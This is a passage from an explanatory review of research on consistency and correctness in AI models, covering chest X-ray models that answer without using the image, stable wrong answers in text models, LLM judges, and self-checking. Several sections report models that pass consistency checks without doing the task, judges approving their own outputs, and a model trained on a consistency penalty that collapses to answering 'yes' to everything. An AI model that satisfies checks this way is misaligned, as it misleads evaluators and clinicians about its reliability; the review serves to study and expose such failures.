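| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | PadChest | 732 | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

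LLaVA-Rad has the lowest flip rate in the study on PadChest, yet for 98.5% of items its answers are consistent across paraphrases and unchanged when the X-ray is removed. Across the ten results, the any-flip rate correlates at −0.89 with the share of such items. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this pattern the consistency–safety paradox, but warn that ten results are a small sample.

### Part of the correlation is arithmetic

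An item whose answer flips between paraphrases can't be in the consistent, unchanged class. Each such item therefore reduces the number that could be in that class, whatever the model does with the image.

Suppose five models each keep their answer without the X-ray on 70% of items, and this rate is the same for consistent and inconsistent items. If their any-flip rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the shares of items that are both consistent and unchanged without the image are 63%, 56%, 49%, 42% and 35%. The correlation between the any-flip rate and this share is exactly −1, although all five models use the image equally.

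Counting every unchanged item, consistent or not, avoids this problem. The shares then range from 43% for MedGemma to 99% for LLaVA-Rad, both on PadChest, and their correlation with the any-flip rate is −0.83. Most of the correlation remains, but it depends heavily on those two results. Without them it weakens to −0.49, with only eight points left.

Another way to remove the arithmetic is to measure the share of consistent items that is unchanged. This is closest to what an evaluator would want to know about a model that has passed a paraphrase test. Here the correlation is −0.57. If the ten results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.88 to 0.10, which includes zero. They aren't independent, since they come from five versions of two models and share the same questions.

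Close calls could produce a correlation too, since either rewording the question or removing the X-ray can easily tip them.

### Why a perfect reader would look dangerous

Sadanandan and Behzadan report the accuracy for each class on PadChest. The last column below is derived from their figures and doesn't appear in the paper. When removing the X-ray changes a yes/no answer, exactly one of the two answers is right, so the class sizes and accuracies determine each model's accuracy without the X-ray.

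| Model | Consistent, changed | Inconsistent, changed | Consistent, unchanged | Inconsistent, unchanged | All, with X-ray | All, without X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 6.2% | 0.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers tuned | 26.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma, 34 layers tuned | 1.5% | 5.8% | 54.7% | 43.1% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | – | 100.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
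| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 0.0% | 7.9% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% |

The researchers call this an accuracy trap because the answers that ignore the image look better than the answers that depend on it. They explain that 81% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model can be right 81% of the time by always answering "yes".

The same 81% undermines the classification. A model that answers every question correctly with the image, but always answers "yes" without it, would have 81% of its items in the consistent, unchanged class. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than 50% of its items in that class, so their checklist would flag this model.

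The reference point is even higher for MedGemma, whose text-only answers were right on 844 of the 861 items. A perfect reader with the same text-only answers would change only the 17 wrong ones, leaving 98% of its items in the consistent, unchanged class. MedGemma has only 9.1% of its items in that class, the lowest share in the study, largely because it changed hundreds of right answers to wrong ones.

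This also explains why the class called "Ideal" is only 0% to 26% accurate. A changed answer can be right only if the text-only answer was wrong, and MedGemma had only 17 wrong text-only answers. It changed 492 answers when it had the X-ray, and 6 of the new answers were right. The version with 34 tuned layers had 329 wrong text-only answers but corrected only 5 of them with the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan respond to the worry about the 81% by splitting the items by correct answer. For the version with 5 tuned layers, 49% of the "yes" items and 76% of the "no" items are consistent under paraphrase and unchanged without the image, so the effect isn't confined to "yes" items. But this model's text-only answers were right on 98.3% of items, so they must have been right on most of the "no" items, and a model that read the images perfectly would also leave those answers unchanged.

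A text-only accuracy of 98% is strange. Always answering "yes" would score 81%, so MedGemma must also have correctly answered about nine in ten of the questions whose answer was "no", without seeing any X-ray. Either the wording of the questions nearly reveals the answers, or something is wrong with the answer key. The drop to 42.3% when the X-ray was added is just as strange. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* that the same model scored 66.4% with the X-ray on a balanced set of 250 PadChest questions.

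According to a later data file from SAIL Lab (2026), earlier scripts had set every reference answer to "yes". That can't be exactly what happened here, because 19% of the answers are "no", but the error is still a reason to check the answer key before relying on these accuracies.

### How the items and rewordings were chosen

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the 861 PadChest items a "flip bank" but don't explain how they chose them. PSF-Med uses the name FlipBank for 158 MIMIC-CXR cases chosen because MedGemma-4B had answered the two wordings differently. If Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the PadChest items the same way, a high flip rate for MedGemma was guaranteed.

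The figures suggest that they did. MedGemma's flip rate is 81.7% on the 861 items but 13.6% on the balanced PadChest set. Even if the 13.6% is a rate per pair of question and rewording, five rewordings per question could raise the share of questions with at least one flip to at most 68%.

Such a selection would distort the correlation. It would pick out questions on which MedGemma was nearly undecided, so its answers to them would also change easily when the X-ray was removed. MedGemma would therefore show more flips and fewer unchanged items, and its result contributes most to the negative correlation. Almost any other model would look more consistent than MedGemma on this set, because the set would consist of MedGemma's failures.

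Some of the rewordings may also change the question's meaning. Each MIMIC-CXR question has five rewordings, drawn from types that include negation patterns, and PSF-Med's judge rejected 93.3% of the negation patterns it checked because they weren't equivalent to the original question. *Consistent but Dangerous* doesn't report whether its own set contains any of the rejected rewordings. If it does, the test favours models that ignore the image. A model that reads the image correctly gives opposite answers to a question and its negation, so it fails the test, while a model that answers "yes" to everything passes.

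One type of rewording can make a large difference under the all-paraphrases criterion. In the February version of PSF-Med, negation patterns changed the answer 39.4% of the time, while the other four types changed it between 7.2% and 10.4% of the time. If each question had one rewording of each type and flips were independent, at least one rewording would change the answer for 57% of questions. Without the negation pattern, that figure would be 30%.

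The results for individual findings have a similar weakness. For MedGemma with 5 tuned layers, the share of PadChest answers that were consistent across paraphrases and unchanged without the image was 95.7% for degenerative changes of the spine, 80.4% for an enlarged heart and 0% for infiltrates (hazy areas in the lung). Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model has to use the image for findings like infiltrates, which need precise localisation.

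But without an X-ray, the model always gives the same answer to the same question text, because the procedure involves no randomness. In the printed example, it answered "yes" to the infiltrates question without the X-ray and "no" with it, and the correct answer was "yes". A model that answered "no" to this question for every X-ray and "yes" without one would also have a share of 0%.

### Confidence, swaps and black images

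Sadanandan and Behzadan also test whether low confidence could identify the consistent, unchanged answers. They measure confidence by entropy, which for a yes/no answer is highest when the model gives both options a probability of 50%. On PadChest, the consistent, unchanged answers had lower entropy than the inconsistent, changed ones. A hospital that rejected uncertain answers would therefore tend to remove answers that depended on the image and keep answers that didn't.

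That comparison varies both consistency and reliance on the image. Isolating reliance on the image requires comparing consistent answers that change without the image to consistent answers that don't. Inconsistent answers would probably have high entropy anyway. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trace flips and miscalibrated confidence to a common cause.

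The entropy figures also pool all five models. The original MedGemma accounts for 57% of the inconsistent, changed items, and the original LLaVA-Rad accounts for 34% of the consistent, unchanged ones. Some of the entropy difference between the classes may therefore come from differences between the models.

To check the removal test, the researchers replaced each X-ray with five random others. Depending on the model, consistent, unchanged answers stayed the same in 78% to 97% of swaps, and consistent, changed answers in 26% to 77%. This gap does not establish that the two classes differ in their use of the image, because a perfect reader would show the same split on PadChest. Its unchanged items are those whose true answer is "yes", and its changed items are those whose true answer is "no". If the replacements came from the same pool, 81% would have the answer "yes" and 19% "no", so the perfect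 reader's unchanged answers would stay the same in far more swaps.

The swap check is more informative on a balanced set such as the MIMIC-CXR one, where a model that read every X-ray correctly would keep about 50% of its answers in both classes. The swaps covered all 4,497 items from both datasets, so the lowest figure, 78%, may not hold on MIMIC-CXR alone. If it does, the answers there depend too little on which patient the X-ray shows.

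A black image gave the same answer as the real X-ray for 97% to 100% of the consistent, unchanged items. The two ways of removing the image therefore agree for these models, whereas in the driving study grey images and missing images led to opposite conclusions. This agreement isn't separate evidence that the models ignore the X-ray, because even a model that read X-rays perfectly might well give the same default answer for a black image as for a missing one.

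### Which results hold up

LLaVA-Rad's result on PadChest holds up against all these objections. Its text-only answers were right on 600 of 732 items, so a perfect reader starting from them would have changed the other 132 after seeing the X-rays, but LLaVA-Rad changed only 5 answers. The leaderboard results support this, since the model also answered "yes" to more than 98% of PadChest questions there. The X-ray measurably shifted its probabilities on nearly every item, but rarely enough to change the answer. This model would have ranked as the most reliable of all on a paraphrase test.

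Two of the MIMIC-CXR results also look bad. On a balanced set whose questions contain no clues to the answers, a perfect reader would change half of its answers without the image. LLaVA-Rad changed 21% and MedGemma with 34 tuned layers changed 19%. Clues in the text could explain these low rates only if the text alone revealed the answer about 80% of the time. That isn't impossible given the 98% on PadChest, and reporting the text-only accuracy would settle it. The original MedGemma changed 45%, close to what a perfect reader would. A future test could make this explanation less plausible by balancing the correct answers separately for each finding, so that the name of the finding gives no clue to the answer.

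*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reaches a similar conclusion with a stronger swap test. It used 2,548 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR and replaced each X-ray with one that had the opposite correct answer, so a perfect reader would reverse every answer. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed, and another changed its answers without following the correct label. Four systems did use the image, but after the swap they kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. A medical model that was given only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that had the X-ray. On the questions that needed the image, the best system beat this text-only model by only 10.4% in balanced accuracy, which gives "yes" and "no" questions equal weight.

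In August 2026, SAIL Lab applied the four-way classification to newer general-purpose models, using the 500 hardest questions from each dataset. The file includes text-only accuracy, so it allows the comparison that the original study lacked. These are the results for PadChest, where 40% of the correct answers are "yes". The last two columns show how the text-only answers changed when the X-ray was added.

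| Model | Consistent, unchanged | Accuracy without X-ray | Accuracy with X-ray | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 63% | 88% | 127 of 187 | 2 of 313 |
| Kimi K3 | 84% | 68% | 77% | 49 of 141 | 9 of 306 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78% | 83% | 80% | 39 of 85 | 52 of 414 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking on | 67% | 73% | 72% | 56 of 129 | 65 of 357 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 76% | 82% | 72% | 20 of 89 | 71 of 411 |

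GPT-5.6 Sol reads these X-rays well. The image raised its accuracy by 25 points, and 127 of the 129 answers the image changed were right. Yet its answers to 69% of the items are consistent across paraphrases and unchanged by the image, so it would fail the 50% rule. With thinking on, Claude Opus 5 has a slightly lower percentage, although the X-ray didn't improve its accuracy.

On MIMIC-CXR, where 59% of the correct answers are "yes", the classification works better. GPT-5.6 Sol has the smallest consistent, unchanged share (30%) and gains the most from the X-ray (26 points). Claude Opus 5 has the largest share (about 64% in both modes) and gains 0 to 2 points. Kimi K3 and GPT-5-mini fall in between on both measures, in the same order.

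The trade-off is weaker in these models. The correlation between the any-flip rate and the share of unchanged answers is −0.52 across all 15 results and 0.11 across the five on MIMIC-CXR. Random variation accounts for some of the flips. The lab repeated the identical prompt only for GPT-5-mini, whose answer changed on 2.0% of the PadChest questions and 7.5% of the MIMIC-CXR ones. Rewording changed its answer on 2.4% of PadChest pairs and 11.2% of MIMIC-CXR pairs, so wording has a small effect on PadChest and a modest one on MIMIC-CXR.

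All the PadChest percentages are much less certain than a sample of 500 questions would suggest, because the set has only 47 different question texts. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its answer without the X-ray on 74% of the items. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 70% to 78% if the items are treated as independent, but 31% to 91% after accounting for the repeated texts.

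## Stable errors in text-only models

Text-only models can also be consistently wrong, as LLaVA-Rad was when it kept answering "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, was asked to choose who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. It kept choosing Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Changing the prompt rarely changed the answer, so a consistency check would have missed the error.

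### Errors that vary and errors that persist

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separate wrong answers that vary with the prompt from wrong answers that persist. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions. Wrong answers that vary can confuse users or let someone pick the version they like, while those that persist spread misinformation, and measuring the model's uncertainty won't reveal them.

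They tested 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their main results cover TruthfulQA, Med-HALT (medical exam questions) and Wiki-FACTOR (picking the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage). Only Wiki-FACTOR involved paraphrases. For TruthfulQA they shuffled six example questions at the start of the prompt, and for Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options.

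For each model they report its average accuracy and the share of questions on which any two prompts led to different answers, which is an any-flip rate for prompts in general. These two figures set a minimum for the share of stable errors. If the answer varied on a share α of questions, the model was either always right or always wrong on the other 1 − α. The share that was always right can't exceed the average accuracy A, so

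share of stable errors ≥ 1 − α − A

The last column of the table applies this formula to two of the models.

| Benchmark | What changed | Model | Accuracy | Answer varied | Stable errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of examples, 50 versions | Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | Order of examples, 50 versions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 44% |
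| Med-HALT | Order of options, 20 versions | Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 5% |
| Med-HALT | Order of options, 20 versions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 34% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, 10 versions | Llama 2 13B Chat | 50.3% | 47.1% | 3% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, 10 versions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.4% | 42.3% | 9% |

On Med-HALT, the two models are almost equally accurate, but Llama 3 8B Instruct is far more consistent. Much of that consistency comes from repeated mistakes. Llama gave the same wrong answer under all 20 orders on at least a third of the questions.

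Across all 16 models, the minimum is 44% to 64% on TruthfulQA, 3% to 31% on Wiki-FACTOR and 0% to 34% on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' content. They suspect that models are effectively guessing on Med-HALT, whereas TruthfulQA collects popular misconceptions, which models repeat. But the comparison can't separate the effect of content from that of the prompt changes, which also differed between benchmarks. Reordering the examples leaves the question and its options unchanged, so answers should vary less than they do after reordering the options.

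Guessing doesn't explain the Med-HALT results well either. Pythia-6.9B was right only 28% of the time, not far above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Yet on 62% of the questions it gave the same answer under all 20 orders, and most of those answers were wrong. Independent guesses would almost never match across all 20 orders.

Some stable errors may come from the benchmark or the scoring method rather than the model. One Med-HALT question requires diagnosing a rash from a picture that the benchmark doesn't include. A TruthfulQA question asks for Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and "Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi" is marked wrong in the answer key, although Fermi became a US citizen. On TruthfulQA and Wiki-FACTOR, the evaluators also used log-likelihood scoring, so a false option can score highest every time because its wording is smoother.

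A small language model wrote the Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases, and nobody checked whether they kept the meaning. Paraphrases that changed the meaning would make answers vary more, so the true share of stable errors on that benchmark could be higher than measured.

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) reserves "hallucination" for instability and counts answers that are stable but wrong as ordinary incorrectness. Under that definition, a model can have a very low hallucination rate and still be wrong most of the time. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting stability and correctness separately in language models' scientific decision-making.

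### Detectors and retrieval

Several methods for detecting false answers measure how uncertain the model is. Ganesh and colleagues tested four of them on the three main benchmarks. For each model, they averaged each method's scores separately for right and wrong answers, and for stable and varying answers, then tested whether the averages in each pair differed.

Detector scores differed significantly between stable and varying answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, and between right and wrong answers in six. The researchers conclude that the detectors pick up consistency and not correctness. This fits TruthfulQA, where no detector separated right from wrong answers, but it is too strong for Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR, where three of the four did. Stable errors were also most common on TruthfulQA, and the result there agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that a check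 for disagreement misses errors a model repeats.

Giving a model a document that contains the right answer can correct a stable error, but the model becomes less consistent if this works for only some paraphrases. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly said that a bar owner called Tarracino had retired in 1992. The researchers then added a search program that finds Wikipedia text by matching words. When a paraphrase of the passage led the program to a document with the correct year, 1989, the model corrected itself, but it kept its old answer for the other paraphrases.

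The probability that two paraphrases got the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Measured by consistency, the model got worse, although it had gone from mostly wrong to sometimes right.

Much of the remaining inconsistency seems to arise because rewording a question changes which documents the search returns. On Wiki-FACTOR, different paraphrases retrieved different documents for 24% to 29% of the questions that a model got consistently right, and for 69% to 75% of those on which its answers varied. When a search-based system changes its answer between paraphrases, an evaluator should therefore check whether the model received the same document both times.

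### Judges that repeat the wrong verdict

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. A standard check is to swap the order of the answers and see whether the model still prefers the same one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often the verdict stays the same with how often it is right in both orders.

The test started with 2,092 questions that have known answers, covering medicine, law, maths and other subjects. GPT-4o expanded most of the correct answers into short explanations and wrote a flawed version of each. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Each pair also had a more polished version and a version with a longer flawed answer, making 6,276 pairs in total. Seven judges saw each pair in both orders. The last column below follows from the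 first two.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders | Same wrong verdict | Right, if the verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% | 97% |
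| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were consistent in 80.9% of cases, but a quarter of those consistent verdicts were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistent verdicts were nearly always correct. An evaluator can't distinguish these two kinds of judge from consistency scores alone, although in this test the more consistent judges were also right more often.

The ranking is less reliable when the wording changes instead of the order. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on the plain and polished versions of 95.5% of pairs, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 95.1%. But GPT-4o was right on both versions of only 90.3% of pairs, compared with 93.7% for Claude.

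Even those figures may overstate some judges' reliability. Llama-3.3-70B was right on both the plain and polished versions of 95.0% of pairs, but its accuracy on the plain pairs was only about 91.5% when averaged over both answer orders. A judge can't be right on both versions more often than it is right on the plain one, so the style test must have used a single order, probably the original, in which the correct answer always comes first. A judge that favours the first answer would then look both consistent and accurate.

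A judge with a high overall score can also be weak on one type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent judge under the order swap, but the worst at detecting a missing qualification. It preferred the complete answer in 86% of those pairs, compared with 92% to 95% for the other six judges. It also came last on this type of error in a smaller set of 200 questions for which it had written the flawed answers itself, though the judges' scores were closer together.

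On that smaller set, the share of pairs that each judge got right in both orders fell by 12 to 34 percentage points. The exact figures in the table therefore depend on how GPT-4o writes mistakes.

### Judges that miss a change in the claim

Swapping two answers tests invariance. Chen and colleagues also tested sensitivity, by editing scientific claims to go beyond their evidence. On average, their seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

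These figures depend on people agreeing about which edits matter, so the researchers kept the steps separate:

1. One language model edited a sentence.
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed.
3. Three people saw both sentences and the evidence, without knowing which was the original. They decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.
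4. Models from other families acted as judges.

The people labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed 85.2% of the time on average. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate the claim. Of the 190 edits meant to be harmless, the researchers dropped all those that made sentences longer, which left 96. The 94.5% figure therefore covers only changes in formatting, clause order and formality.

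Chen and colleagues divide the exaggerations into two types. A *scope* edit makes a claim cover more cases, for instance by changing "some" to "all". A *strength* edit makes it more definite, for instance by changing "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise". The table shows how often each edit changed the verdict, averaged over the judges.

| Edit | Type | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
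| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
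| Make the style more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

Judges noticed 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven noticed scope edits more often, though for one judge the difference was only 0.3 points. Deleting conditions was grouped with the strength edits, but it could also count as a scope edit, since a claim without its conditions covers more cases. Moving it to the scope group would widen the gap from 12 to 16 points.

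As a result, a judge may approve a summary that has turned "may help" into "helps". The abstract also states that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the study didn't measure this.

On average, the judges changed their verdicts on 31.9% of the exaggerations, but the rates varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56.1% and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%. These rates come from cutoffs that keep at least 90% of each judge's verdicts stable on harmless edits, so they show how sensitive the judges remain when an evaluator requires consistency.

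Chen and colleagues suggest that this went unnoticed because the usual tests of judges can be partly solved without reading for meaning. They trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. On four public sets of paired responses, the classifiers picked the preferred response 55% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Short strings of letters carry some content, so not all of this accuracy comes from shortcuts. But the result resembles the chest X-ray benchmark that a small model solved without images, and it makes agreement with the labels weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems.

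### Responding to the input without doing the task

A judge that never reacts to the evidence fails a sensitivity test, but a model can react reliably to what it is shown and still not do the task. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, built a guessing game in which the quality of each answer can be calculated.

The model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet. It must choose one of six size descriptions to help a listener pick out that pair from 100 pairs. "About the size of a football" fits this pair best, but it also fits many of the other objects. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but narrows the possibilities more.

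Huynh scored each chosen description by the probability an ideal listener would give the right pair after hearing it, scaled so that the worst available description scored 0 and the best scored 1. Always choosing the description that fits best would score 0.69 on average, and choosing at random would score 0.46.

The test covered seven small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and used three ways of reading the choice from each model's probabilities, for a total of 21 combinations. To measure whether a choice depended on the objects, Huynh listed the descriptions in two orders and checked whether the model chose the same one both times. Huynh then subtracted the agreement that a general preference for certain descriptions would produce by chance.

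All 21 combinations gave more consistent answers than their preferences could explain, but eight had scores indistinguishable from random choice. One version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had the fourth highest consistency after correcting for preferences (0.22), but scored only 0.02 above random. Across the 21 combinations, the correlation between responding to the objects and scoring above random was only 0.30. A simple program that compared word meanings without modeling a listener scored higher than 15 of the 21.

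The contrast is less clear than "21 out of 21" suggests. The smallest corrected agreement was 0.024, or three of the 125 secret pairs, which could easily be chance. The result also holds only for size. On the game's three other kinds of description, some combinations didn't respond to the objects at all. Scores described as "not distinguishable from random" may still differ from random, because with 125 pairs they are uncertain by about 0.06 either way.

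The strongest cases still show that these models were responding to something about the objects that had little to do with helping the listener, though Huynh couldn't identify what it was. A swap test also can't show whether a model is using the right part of the evidence. Checking that requires a correct answer for each case or another independent standard.

### When a model checks its own work

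Another form of consistency matters for systems in which a model reviews its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked each of ten models to produce an output with a certain property and then to judge whether the output had it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers it. This differs from consistency under paraphrase because writing and checking are different tasks.

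The tests used 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. Models usually recognised their own valid examples of a concept, with an average score of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were less reliable on examples they had generated as invalid, with an average score of 0.67.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at medical errors that doctors had confirmed. Models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. They call this the consistency dilemma. Consistency makes an automated system easier to run, but the more consistent models were not safer.

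The finding is an association across ten models, and it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they have written. Mistral Large scored 0.64 on its own valid examples and −0.44 on its own invalid ones, as if it tended to call everything valid. This tendency would raise agreement on some of the tests and also let mistakes through. It can't explain all the results, because such a model would fail the tests where the right response is to reject.

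### When agreement does point to the right answer

In many settings, consistent answers are more likely to be correct. On ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, models answered more consistently on facts they got right under at least one phrasing than on facts they never got right.

A simple model shows why, and when to expect the opposite. Suppose each wording of a question has a probability θ of getting the right answer, independently of the others, and that the wrong answers are spread evenly over m possibilities. Two wordings agree if both are right, or if both give the same wrong answer:

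P(agree) = θ² + (1 − θ)²/m

The probability that an answer is right, given that two wordings agree on it, is therefore

P(right | agree) = θ² / (θ² + (1 − θ)²/m)

| Chance of being right under one wording (θ) | Right if two agree, ten possible wrong answers | Right if two agree, one possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 69% |
| 40% | 82% | 31% |
| 20% | 38% | 6% |

With ten possible wrong answers, agreement makes it more likely that the answer is correct in every row, because mistakes rarely coincide. When only one wrong answer is possible, as in a yes/no question, agreement makes a correct answer less likely if the model is wrong more often than right. A popular misconception can have the same effect on an open question, because it makes all the wrong answers the same. Agreement can therefore be a useful sign of correctness for birthplaces but a poor one for TruthfulQA or a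 difficult X-ray.

On suitable questions, accuracy can closely track the stability of a model's repeated answers. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an informal test by an engineer, put 640 questions on eight topics to four models and found an almost perfect relationship between the two (R² = 0.995). An R² that high almost certainly comes from comparing averages over groups of questions, so it is weaker evidence about any single answer. The test also repeated questions without rewording them. The procedure first checks that the model can answer a simple question on the topic, which removes some cases where a model is consistently wrong.

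An evaluator can use agreement in this way after measuring how often consistent answers are right on similar questions with known answers. The benefit varies between judges. When a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair in the two orders, exactly one is right, so these verdicts are right only half the time. Discarding such pairs would raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the remaining pairs from 71% to 75% and leave 19% of the pairs undecided. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would raise accuracy from 97% to 98% and leave 3% undecided.

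## Training models to be consistent

Developers can train a model to answer consistently, rather than discard its inconsistent answers. One method penalises the model when it answers two wordings of the same question differently. Another trains it on reworded questions paired with the correct answers. The penalty alone can backfire, because a model can avoid it by answering "yes" to every question.

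### Penalising different answers

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Elazar and colleagues, who built ParaRel, wanted BERT to complete every pattern for a fact with the same answer. They could not simply penalise a change in the top answer, because a small adjustment to the weights usually leaves it the same, so the training would not know which way to go. They compared the probabilities of all the candidate answers instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

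D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a)/Q(a))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) can differ, the researchers added the two, then summed the results over all pairs of patterns. They combined this consistency loss with BERT's ordinary task of predicting hidden words. They trained on three types of fact and tested on 25 others.

| Training | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Right under every pattern |
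|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Word prediction only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training on word prediction alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement. Training on the consistency loss alone produced the most consistent model, but it was less accurate than always guessing the most common answer, which scored 24.4%.

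Sadanandan and Behzadan used a similar loss to train MedGemma on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Let p be the probability of "yes" under the original wording and p′ the probability under a rewording. Their symmetric KL loss is the average of the two divergences, which simplifies to

L = ½ (p − p′)(m − m′)

where m = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log odds of "yes", and m′ is the same for p′. The two brackets always have the same sign, so L is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p′. If rewording lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss is 0.27, although the answer is still "yes". If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips, but the loss is below 0.001.

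This formula doesn't include the X-ray's content or the correct answer. The loss is zero, the lowest possible, for a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, for one that answers from the base rate, and for one that reads every X-ray perfectly. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma on this loss alone, it answered "yes" to every question after one pass through the training data, and its accuracy on a balanced set fell from 84% to about 50%.

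They therefore added a term for accuracy. If y is the correct answer, the term is

−ln p(y) − ln p′(y)

On a balanced set, a model that gives every question the same probability has an accuracy loss of at least 1.39 per pair of wordings. As in ordinary training, the incentive to use the X-ray is weaker when most correct answers are the same.

Training on 500 pairs with both loss terms reduced flips on 158 balanced questions from 23 to 7, and correct answers from 133 to 130. On 250 balanced PadChest questions, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. (Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% is a possible share of 250, so the researchers may have counted the answers to both wordings.) The combined loss prevented the collapse, but these tests always included the X-ray, so they don't show whether the model used it less after training.

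### Before and after tuning

*Consistent but Dangerous* did test the models without the X-ray. The table shows how each result changed with tuning. MedGemma's three figures are for the original model, the version with 5 layers tuned and the version with all 34 tuned. "Unchanged" means that removing the X-ray did not change the answer.

| Model and dataset | Any-flip rate | Consistent, unchanged | All unchanged |
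|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% → 20.4% → 4.1% | 25.5% → 58.2% → 78.6% | 55.1% → 65.3% → 80.6% |
| MedGemma, PadChest | 81.7% → 43.6% → 23.8% | 9.1% → 53.8% → 60.7% | 42.9% → 71.8% → 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% → 21.8% | 65.4% → 56.4% | 79.5% → 67.9% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% → 25.4% | 98.5% → 44.7% | 99.3% → 64.9% |

On the balanced MIMIC-CXR set, the share of MedGemma's answers that were both consistent across paraphrases and unchanged without the X-ray rose by 53 points after tuning. This overstates how much the model learned to ignore the X-ray, because the share of all unchanged answers, consistent or not, rose by only about 25 points. The rest came from answers that already matched the text-only answer but used to vary with the wording. With 5 tuned layers, the number of unchanged answers rose only from 54 to 64 out of 98, so most of the apparent danger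 in that version existed before the tuning.

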